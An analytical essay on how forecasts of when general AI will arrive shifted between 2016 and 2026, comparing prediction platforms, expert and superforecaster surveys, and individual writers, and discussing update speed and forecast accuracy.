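| End of October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Early 2023 | 2025 or 2026 | About 2033 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| By October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

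80,000 Hours reports that over four years, the forecast for general AI fell from 50 years away to five, moving its arrival from about 2070 to about 2030. About three quarters of that shift in date had happened by the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The forecast for weakly general AI has been much less steady. The predicted date moved 18 years earlier within months in 2020, 15 years later by October 2021, and six years earlier all at once in April 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) remarked that everyone had been talking about the question. Forecasters put weakly general AI a little over two years away in March 2023, and two years away in both October 2025 and June 2026. The 2023 forecast was too early, at least for the announcement of a system that had passed every test.

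The forecast date for general AI moved more than three years later during 2025 and then almost all the way back in 2026. The middle half of the community's probability distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, spanned about 11 years in February 2025, nearly 17 in October 2025 and under nine a year later. The latest values predate METR's November assessment of Anthropic, so they don't show how forecasters reacted to it.

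### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The institute's chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, ran the research that first identified superforecasters. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general made forecasts about extinction, other catastrophes and related questions. In four stages, they worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. The institute gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

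The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. If everyone is trying to work out the truth, a good guess at the others' answers should be close to the truth. However, a forecaster with good private reasons to disagree gains nothing by acting on them.

The institute also needed someone to decide whether AGI had arrived, and it chose Nick Bostrom. Participants gave the chance that he would affirm that AGI existed by each date:

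| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

These are medians of small groups, and the row for AI experts covers only five people. Even with discussion, the spread of the AI experts' answers roughly tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by 42%.

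The tournament also asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, defined as a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. Hadshar judges this milestone harder than the one in Metaculus's first question and easier than the one in its second. On the day the tournament closed, Metaculus forecasters gave 2028 for the first and 2040 for the second, so the superforecasters expected advanced AI 20 years later than the Metaculus forecasters expected a harder milestone.

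The superforecasters' later answers were hard to reconcile with their earlier ones, and most of them probably had no settled view. In a survey after the tournament, without prizes or teamwork, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, lower than their earlier 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or something equally transformative, and Bostrom might accept a lower standard. But about 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, although only 26% had put its chance by 2070 at 50% or more.

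Hadshar also put some of the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's biological anchors model. The median date for transformative AI came out at about 2080, compared with 2052 using Cotra's own inputs. Cotra had already underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, and the superforecasters expected even slower improvement, so their estimates of it were further off.

Other forecasters with strong records disagreed with them sharply. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting team with several superforecasters that Lifland helped lead, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, defined as an AI that could pass for a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. ChatGPT's release in the meantime and the team's particular interest in AI may explain part of the gap, but it is still large for groups chosen for the same skill at forecasting events such as elections and wars.

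### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started a panel that should run until 2028, with new questions every month. It began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

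The panel surveys the same people each time, so a change in its answers shows that people changed their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of people raised their rating by more than a point, but 11% lowered theirs by as much, so the averages moved only slightly over nine months of fast progress.

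Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of human professionals in 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor. In a footnote to its summary, the institute instead requires AI to beat *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which would be a higher bar for skill.

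The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median at about 2057. Comparing the panel's 2050 directly with a Metaculus date makes the panel's forecast look about seven years earlier than it is.

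The panel also forecast the stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

In longer-range answers to the same question, the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would handle eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, which would be complete in September 2027 at METR's original, slower estimate of seven months per doubling. Reaching eight hours only at the end of 2030 implies a doubling time of nearly two years. The experts may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown.

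### Two complaints about the panel's questions

The panel's first survey described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by the end of 2030 and asked how panelists would later judge which had come true. One critic objected that even the slow scenario was close to AGI. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and write songs as good as a major label's. Household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less progress had no scenario to choose, and calling this one slow could make fast progress look normal.

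A researcher who worked on the report replied that panelists only had to pick the *best match*, so the slow scenario also covered even slower progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The reply is fair, but a reader who saw only "28% slow" would not know that this figure included people who expected almost no progress. The institute agreed to add the qualification.

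The second complaint was more serious. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030. Those numbers can differ, just as a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Suppose a panelist is 51% sure of rapid progress and otherwise expects almost no progress. Nearly everyone will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and nearly nobody will if it isn't, so neither 51% nor 100% is obviously the right answer.

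The institute first defended reading the answers as probabilities. Then titotal, the blogger who had criticized the *AI 2027* model, took up the objection, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake because panelists estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. They are still forecasting other people's opinions, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2032 but thinks colleagues will argue about the definition until 2040 should answer 2040.

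### Why the panel's date is so much later

In June 2026, weeks after the panel answered, the Metaculus median for general AI was February 2033, about 24 years before the experts' ordinary median. Part of the gap comes from the definitions. An AI could do well on the few tests Metaculus uses and still not meet the panel's definition of AGI, which requires it to do well in every occupation, at a limited cost, and to persuade most of the panel. Self-selection and the heavy weight on recent forecasts probably also make the Metaculus median earlier. The panel's short-range forecasts of AI's abilities, however, have tended to be too low. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a top score of 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, but a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

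Superforecasters have moved closer to the experts since 2022. That year they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050, and in 2026 their answers implied about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The experts' estimate changed little, from 45.5% by 2050 to about 40%. The comparison is rough because the respondents and definitions differed. But in 2022 the experts expected advanced AI 14 years before the superforecasters did, and by 2026 the superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did.

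## Which events moved which writers

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel barely changed its average view of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Over the same months, several public writers moved their dates by a year or more and usually gave a reason.

A revision that comes soon after an event may have another cause, so the table separates revisions whose writer named the event as a reason from those that only came at about the same time. Single years are median dates for AGI unless otherwise noted.

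| Event | Revisions whose writer named it | Revisions at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go | None | None |
| Mid-2020: OpenAI releases GPT-3, a language model that can pick up a task from a few examples | None | Kokotajlo: 2050 to 2030 |
| November 2022 and March 2023: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, then GPT-4 | Hinton: 30–50 years away to 5–20. Bengio: decades or centuries away to years or decades. Lifland, probably: 2050 to 2038 | Kokotajlo: 2029 to 2027 |
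| Late 2024: reports that larger training runs bring smaller gains | Kokotajlo: 2027 to 2028 | Lifland: 2035 to 2032 |
| August 2025: GPT-5 disappoints many people | None | Greenblatt: AGI before 2029 less likely. Kokotajlo: 2028 to the end of 2029 |
| Early 2026: coding agents improve sharply and sell well | Kokotajlo: December 2030 to mid-2029. Lifland: January 2035 to mid-2033 | Hassabis: 5–10 years away to 3–5 |
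| May to November 2026: AI settles famous open problems in mathematics | Patel: superintelligence most of a decade away to by 2030. Christiano: AI takeover within a year, 4% to about 10% | Hassabis: 3–5 years away to 2–3 |
| 5 November 2026: METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed | Kokotajlo: Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028 to during 2027. Christiano: as above | Hinton: less sure of "ten years" |

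None of these writers gave arrival dates both shortly before and shortly after AlphaGo's match. Yudkowsky lost a bet on the result, and Etzioni thought intelligence involved much more than playing Go.

Kokotajlo's forecast dropped by 20 years in 2020, to 2030, though the 2030 date was for the "point of no return", not AGI. He has said that working with Cotra's spreadsheet changed his intuitions, and her draft came out two months before he gave that date. GPT-3 also seems like an obvious cause, but the AI Futures Project's history of his forecasts does not mention it.

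The table omits Cotra's own 2022 move from 2050 to 2040 because no single event prompted it. Most of the seven reasons she gave were changes in her reasoning or trends that had built up over two years, and a list of events misses updates of this kind.

### Earlier, later, then earlier again

In April 2026 a forecaster plotted how individual people's AGI forecasts had moved since 2023. Tracking the same people avoids the changing samples of the researcher surveys. The plot included only people who had made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty, and whose definition of AGI was close to AI that can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people.

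In 2023 and 2024, most of the writers moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

The forecaster admitted to a good deal of guesswork. Definitions varied, so an AI that outperforms human programmers could count as the same milestone as one that automates 99% of remote work. Many people had not given an 80% range, so the forecaster estimated one for them. The forecaster also rounded the date of every forecast to 2023 or before, early 2025, late 2025 or April 2026. This makes it hard to trace causes, because forecasts from August and December 2025 appear at the same point. People who had not changed their minds also had little reason to publish, which makes the unanimity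 in 2026 less striking.

The forecaster took the pattern as a reason to update immediately. This is sound in principle, because someone who expects to give an event a 40% chance next year, on average, should give it 40% now. But revisions that went earlier, then later, then earlier do not indicate which way the next one will go.

### The slowdown debate of late 2024

*Pretraining* is the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. For years developers had improved models mainly by making this stage larger. In November 2024 several news organizations reported that the leading companies' newest models were improving less than expected. Marcus treated this as the failure of the whole approach.

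A month later OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to Wildeford in *GPT-5*, its test results far exceeded expectations, though the released version was disappointing by comparison. So the dispute was partly about whether other ways of improving models would make up for weaker gains from pretraining.

Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on the same project but moved in opposite directions. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about benchmarks and real work. He said it probably convinced him because the pretraining slowdown had already shaped his intuitions. Lifland moved from 2035 to an earlier date because early versions of the group's model, which came to include the same argument, gave shorter timelines than he expected. The argument was a reason to expect delay, so it counted heavily against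 Kokotajlo's 2027 median, which left little room for delay, while Lifland's 2035 already allowed for a lot.

In March 2025 Todd argued that pretraining, training by trial and error, longer reasoning and better tools would all keep producing gains through 2028. All four were still doing so by October 2026, so the slowdown reports had been a poor guide to later progress. Some of Todd's numerical forecasts were still too low, because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last and often chose a figure between that trend and the older one. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

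### The reception of GPT-5

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, mentioned GPT-5 in the title of his August 2025 revision. But he wrote in a comment on the organization's blog that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release had only prompted him to write it up.

Greenblatt revised his timeline because a prediction about 2025 as a whole had failed. He had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, with AI reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. Companies scaled up trial-and-error training, and several trained models much larger than GPT-4, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. A conversation with Greenblatt then led Kokotajlo to move his forecast to the end of 2029, so the two revisions rest largely on the same evidence.

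One commenter suggested that OpenAI had tried to match its competitors with the smallest and cheapest model it could, which would make GPT-5 a poor measure of AI progress. Marcus, by contrast, took the disappointment as support for what he had long argued.

Other people who pushed their timelines back in 2025 gave reasons unrelated to any one release. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the risk management expert Malcolm Murray said many had done so because they realized how "jagged" AI's performance was, very good at some tasks and poor at others. Lifland had cited evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down. Both reasons raise doubts about whether high test scores would lead to useful work.

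### Why the events of 2026 moved some people and not others

Coding agents, which write, run and correct code with little supervision, weakened those doubts. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, it pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Brooks was unmoved because he considered coding a narrow field and his own predictions were mostly about robots.

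In January, Cotra forecast that AI would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Writing in Planned Obsolescence in March, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

Cotra also questioned how long a horizon AI needs. People can't easily split a one-hour task among several workers, but they routinely split a month-long project. If AI agents could do the same, agents that consistently handled 80-hour tasks might be able to manage software projects of any size. Kokotajlo required a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, for an Automated Coder. That is 25 times longer, or about 4.6 doublings, so at his four-month doubling time, AI would reach Cotra's threshold about a year and a half sooner. She thought the idea probably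 would not fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

The mathematical results surprised nearly everyone. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054, four years later than the median in the 2023 survey. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

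Patel's change of mind is harder to explain from his earlier argument. In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel (2025) doubted the shortest timelines because language models lack *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving at a job through experience. He thought this was why large companies had not rebuilt their work around AI, and that better scores on short tests would not fix it. Proving theorems does not give models this ability either. But if AI research is about to see a surge of results like the one in mathematics, AI may help find a method for continual learning. Marcus accepts the proofs but does not draw that conclusion, because he thinks AI's success may be limited to fields where a machine can check the answer. AI research only partly fits that description, since a computer can score an experiment but someone still has to choose which experiments are worth running.

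METR's November assessment moved people by different amounts, largely because they started with different expectations. The AI Futures Project had thought a speedup as large as METR reported very unlikely, and Lifland and colleagues named the assessment as the biggest influence on their new dates. Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he had already made major ones. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup six weeks earlier, so anyone who had believed it learned much less from METR's assessment.

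Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She noted that Anthropic had warned in its stock market listing filing, published the same week, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The filing is better evidence than an interview, though companies also list risks broadly in such filings to protect themselves.

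In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separated two conclusions that people had been treating as one. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. The second conclusion depends on whether self-improving AI would improve faster over time without more computing power. So someone could have moved their date for automated research by years and their date for superintelligence by much less.

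Two weeks after the assessment, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, for the news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027 because AI was speeding up research. An admission like the one in the headline is informative only when read with the forecast it corrects. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a much smaller speedup in 2026 than METR's figures implied. He was therefore wrong about the pace of research, but nobody can yet say whether he was wrong about when AGI will arrive.

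### Causes other than evidence about AI

Some forecasts moved partly because writers changed what they were forecasting. In August 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project began to assume no deliberate slowdown. A vague definition can also hide a revision. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that this might have meant only the start of a broad range of abilities, though it considers Amodei's full description the fairer reading. If Anthropic later adopted the looser meaning, it could appear to have been right without announcing a change.

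A new job can change a writer's forecast through both evidence and social pressure. Kokotajlo's median fell from 2029 to 2027 at about the time he joined OpenAI and ChatGPT came out. The AI Futures Project's history mentions the job but not ChatGPT. He may have seen unreleased work there or absorbed his colleagues' views. He kept the 2027 median after he left, so social pressure probably doesn't fully explain the change. Cotra had recently joined METR when she raised her forecast in March, but she pointed to specific tasks that anyone could consider. Mowshowitz was surprised at how little acceleration METR's team had expected, so her new colleagues were probably not pushing her toward extreme dates.

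Lifland doesn't remember exactly why he moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but he attributes the change at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. He already knew that such people had short timelines, and hearing the same opinion more often is not new evidence. This revision accounts for only three of the 29 years by which his median fell. But his uncertainty about it also makes the reasons in the table less certain, because he wrote them down in January 2026, sometimes years after the revisions they explain.

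The same problem makes agreement among these writers less impressive. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help with her November post, and Kokotajlo and Lifland published their own revision four days later. They had all read the same assessment and were discussing it with one another, so their revisions amount to far fewer independent judgments than there are writers.

Public attention mostly affects when writers announce a change in their timelines. METR's estimate spread quickly, and a San Diego television station's website carried Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) the same day. A widely reported event gives writers a reason to publish, and readers then tend to credit the event with the whole change. But a writer may have changed their mind before publishing the revision, and in Greenblatt's case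 the evidence had been building for months.

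## Did public writers move sooner than surveys and forecasting platforms?

Researchers, forecasters and public writers all reacted to ChatGPT and to the breakthroughs of 2026, but people mostly remember the writers who spoke up first. A fairer way to compare them is by *update speed*, the number of years a forecaster's predicted arrival date moves earlier per calendar year. Someone who said 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022 has an update speed of +5.

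The calculation compares predicted arrival dates, not the number of years until arrival. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) described the researchers' timeline for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as about eight years shorter than in 2016, since it had fallen from 45 years to 37. But the predicted date had moved only from 2061 to 2059, which was later corrected to 2060.

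### Speeds in three windows

Each speed below is measured between the two comparable statements nearest the ends of the window, so the spans vary. A dash means the forecaster did not give two comparable dates.

| Forecaster | 2016–2022 | 2022–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (HLMI) | +0.2 | +13 | — |
| Metaculus (general AI) | About +14, from 2020 | +4 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo | About +10, from 2018 | +0.7 | −1.6, to April 2026 |
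| Lifland | About +10, from 2021 | +7 | −0.8, to April 2026 |
| Cotra | +5, from 2020 | — | — |
| Hinton | About 0 | About 27 years within months | About 0 |
| Hassabis | — | — | +2 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland are the only writers here who gave median dates in all three windows. Kokotajlo's speed for the first window depends on a 2018 median that Lifland reconstructed years later. Hinton's 2023 change has no meaningful speed, because calculating one would mean dividing 27 years by a few weeks.

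The researchers' date hardly moved for six years, then moved 13 years in a single year. Metaculus forecasters had made most of their shift before ChatGPT came out. In spring 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the forecasters' median date for general AI had gone from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year.

The net change for Metaculus in 2025–2026 is zero because its median for general AI moved out to 2033 and then back to April 2030, where it had been in February 2025. The last part of that return, from 8 November 2030 to 29 April 2030, came between late October and early December 2026. METR published its assessment of Anthropic in the same period.

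### How far a date moves without news

How fast a date should drift later while AGI does not arrive depends on how the forecaster has spread the probability.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2027 and the start of 2047, so the median is the start of 2037. If 2027 and 2028 pass without AGI or any other news, the remaining probability covers the 18 years from the start of 2029, and the median becomes the start of 2038, half a year later for each year that passed. If the forecaster instead thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't already arrived, the median moves a full year later for each year without AGI or other news.

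When a year passes without the forecast event, that year's probability is removed, and the median moves later by enough to cover half that amount. In the 2027–2047 example, a year removes 5 points, so the median has to cover another 2.5, which takes half a year. A forecaster who puts the most probability on the next couple of years should see the median move later by more than a year per year if those years pass without the event.

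Several forecasts have slipped at about this rate. The delays already described give Amodei's forecast a speed of −1 and Musk's about −0.9. On Metaculus, the median for weakly general AI went from January 2026 in the spring of 2023 to June 2028 in June 2026, a speed of about −0.8. In December 2024, the community's answer to Anthony's question was 11 December 2026. People learned a great deal over those three years, but the reasons to expect AGI sooner and later roughly cancelled out, so the forecast moved much as it would have if they had learned nothing that changed their minds.

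The baseline also changes how the researchers' record looks. In 2016 they gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. If they had assigned about 7 points to the years before 2022, then without news their median should have moved to the date by which they had originally given a 53.5% chance. At the average rate between 2025 and 2061, about 1.1 points a year, that date is three years later, in 2064. Their 2022 answer was 2060, about four years earlier than that. The researchers had updated a little, but far less than Metaculus forecasters did in two years.

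By the same reasoning, the 2026 Metaculus median of April 2030 is one or two years earlier than it would be under the quiet baseline.

### Many revisions in the same direction

Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. This is weak evidence that he was updating too slowly, because if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction 1 time in 16.

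That is suggestive, but good forecasters' estimates can also move in the same direction many times in a row. Their probability of AGI by a fixed year should not drift predictably on average, but many small moves one way can be balanced by a rare large move the other way. Their median date can drift predictably. In the constant-chance example, it moves later every year for as long as AGI does not arrive, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

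Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35% between 2020 and 2022, which would not be very strange even if the first forecast was reasonable. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a 15% chance, the probability that the forecast will ever reach 35% is at most 15 ÷ 35, or 43%. The probability that it will ever reach 80% is at most 19%.

It adds little that many writers moved the same way at once, since they were reacting to the same technology.

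Errors in short-range forecasts are better evidence of slow updating because those forecasts can soon be checked. Cotra's forecasts for software in 2026, which she revisited in Planned Obsolescence, were too low, and so were several of Todd's. Todd tends to choose numbers between the old trend and the new one, which looks like slow updating but is also sensible for someone who doesn't know which trend will continue.

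### Who reached an early date first

To see who moved first, one can choose a threshold and find when each forecaster's central date first crossed it. This table uses 2040.

| Forecaster | When the date first reached 2040 or earlier | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2020 | 2030, for the "point of no return" |
| Cotra | August 2022 | About 2040 |
| Metaculus (general AI) | By the end of October 2022 | 2040 |
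| Hinton | May 2023 | 2028–2043 |
| Lifland | January 2024 | 2038 |
| LeCun | October 2024 | About 2030–2034, or later |
| AI researchers (HLMI) | Not by October 2023 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Not by spring 2026 | About 2057 |

Kokotajlo was about two years ahead of the Metaculus question on general AI, but not ahead of the one on weakly general AI. The median for that question was already 2032 in August 2020, three months before his forecast. It moved back to 2047 within about a year, while he kept his early date. Cotra's lead of about two months is too small to mean much.

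The comparison is easier for 2025 and 2026, when Kokotajlo and Metaculus both gave dates often and both changed direction twice. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date later, while the Metaculus median for general AI was still April 2030. The median had moved to 2033 by October 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier. The Metaculus median was February 2033 in June 2026, four months earlier than in October 2025, and reached November 2030 by late October 2026. Kokotajlo therefore changed direction before Metaculus both times, the second time by at least two months.

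Part of this lead may come from how platforms combine forecasts. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, but its median still includes people who haven't reconsidered the question for a while, whereas one person can change a date overnight. Two turns are also a small sample. Kokotajlo's 2025 revision preceded a move in the same direction on Metaculus, but it was a poor guide to AI progress, since he had reversed much of it by the following April.

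### Whose forecasts came closer

Moving early is useful only if the forecast moves in the right direction. Nobody can score most predicted AGI dates yet, so the best available test is how well people forecast the steps along the way. In October 2026, Todd checked forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against 18 months of results.

| Measure | Others' forecasts | Todd's forecast | What happened |
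|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Lower on average than Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | Range included the outcome | 5.7% |
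| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

Todd chose the forecasts to score, including his own, and in 2025 he had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. A finding that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred therefore supports his view. But he counted two of his five formal forecasts as misses, both much too low, and he reported a separate failure on open mathematical problems. Revenue is the only measure he may have overestimated, although the year isn't over.

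One mistake Todd describes, which many other forecasters also make, is expecting benchmark scores to keep rising by the same number of points. Scores often grow exponentially at first, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a two-point rise and expects another will fall further behind each time. Todd says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterward.

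Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found smaller errors when it compared the median forecasts from a different survey with that year's results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the score was 72.6%. Only the forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was off by as much as 20 points. All three forecasts were too low, as Todd also found, but this comparison alone does not suggest that forecasters badly misjudged AI. The results evidently depend a lot on who answers. These respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026, even though he was more bullish than most of his panel.

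The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 2022 tournament's short-range questions and found that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but neither beat simple algorithms. For a quantity with a steady trend, extending the trend may be as accurate as a careful expert's forecast.

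The surveyed researchers have a weaker record on AI. 80,000 Hours points out that in 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably already do it. The 2023 respondents gave a median 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, a milestone that the AI Futures Project now expects in 2027.

*AI 2027*, which many readers found extreme, did better than most forecasts. In August 2026 its writers estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. At 75%, an event the story put 20 months after publication would come after about 27 months, and the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The story wrongly predicted that by August 2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and AI would have become a much bigger issue in the survey the writers had chosen to measure public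 attention. The writers graded their own work and dropped some older predictions from the comparison.

If that pace is about right, Kokotajlo's forecast would have been more accurate if he had not revised his dates in 2025. In January 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. By August he had moved it to November 2027, much closer to what the story's pace implied.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that forecasts like these are on track, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the task lengths projected from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than in Google's. The task lengths in the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times longer than in either company's data. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the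 projections did.

This is a serious objection to treating benchmark progress as progress in useful work, and most of Todd's largest errors concern benchmarks. But it doesn't explain why revenue, which depends on customers finding the systems useful, also beat the superforecasters' estimate. AI systems may be improving at different rates on benchmarks of well-defined tasks and on messy work inside a company. In that case, people who forecast benchmark scores too low may have been less wrong about when AI will replace researchers.

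### Early movers, converts and skeptics

Writers who gave early dates before ChatGPT moved sooner than the surveys. Kokotajlo's estimate was 2030 when AI researchers' was still around 2060, and Cotra's was 2040 more than a year before researchers' reached 2047. The gap in dates is probably smaller than it looks, because definitions differ. The same group of researchers put HLMI and full automation of labor 69 years apart, so a difference of ten or fifteen years between a writer and a survey could be mostly due to wording. Differences in definition affect update speed less, since it compares each forecaster with their own earlier date.

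Selection is a bigger problem. In any large group of forecasters whose guesses differ, someone will be early, and if AI then advances quickly, readers will remember that person. Musk gave an early date before Kokotajlo did, and Musk's 2020 forecast has already failed. A fair test would compare a survey's median with the median forecast from a list of writers chosen in 2018, before anyone knew the outcome, but nobody made such a list. Survey medians also hide respondents with early dates. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so some of them must have expected it about as soon as Kokotajlo did.

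The strongest argument for the early movers is that their near-term forecasts have been more accurate than the surveys', not that they spoke first. But their November 2026 revision could still be too large. Tadepalli thinks people are now updating too quickly, and since Kokotajlo and Lifland have reversed direction twice in two years, a third reversal would not be surprising.

The writers who changed their views in 2023 did not move sooner than the forecasting platforms. Before ChatGPT, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was 2040. Hinton reached a similar date about six months later, but by then the Metaculus median was in the early 2030s, earlier than the middle of his range.

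It is impossible to tell whether Hinton and Bengio moved before other AI researchers, because AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2022 and again in October 2023, and the 13-year change in their forecasts could have happened at any time in between. Many researchers may have changed their minds in the same weeks as Hinton without anyone asking them. Readers learned Hinton's view in May 2023 but the surveyed researchers' views only in January 2024, because surveys take months or years to come out. So people who follow the news will tend to think that famous scientists lead their field, even when those scientists change their minds at the same time as everyone else.

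Bengio's ranges are too wide to measure how fast he updated. Hinton made one very large revision and has kept his central date in the mid-2030s since 2023, so he has moved less since that revision than Metaculus, Kokotajlo or Lifland.

LeCun is the only skeptic whose dates show a clear revision. He was the last in the table to reach 2040, but by then his lower estimate was earlier than the researchers' 2047 estimate, which articles were still quoting. Marcus has ruled out AGI for particular years without giving a median, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the question, so their update speeds can't be measured.

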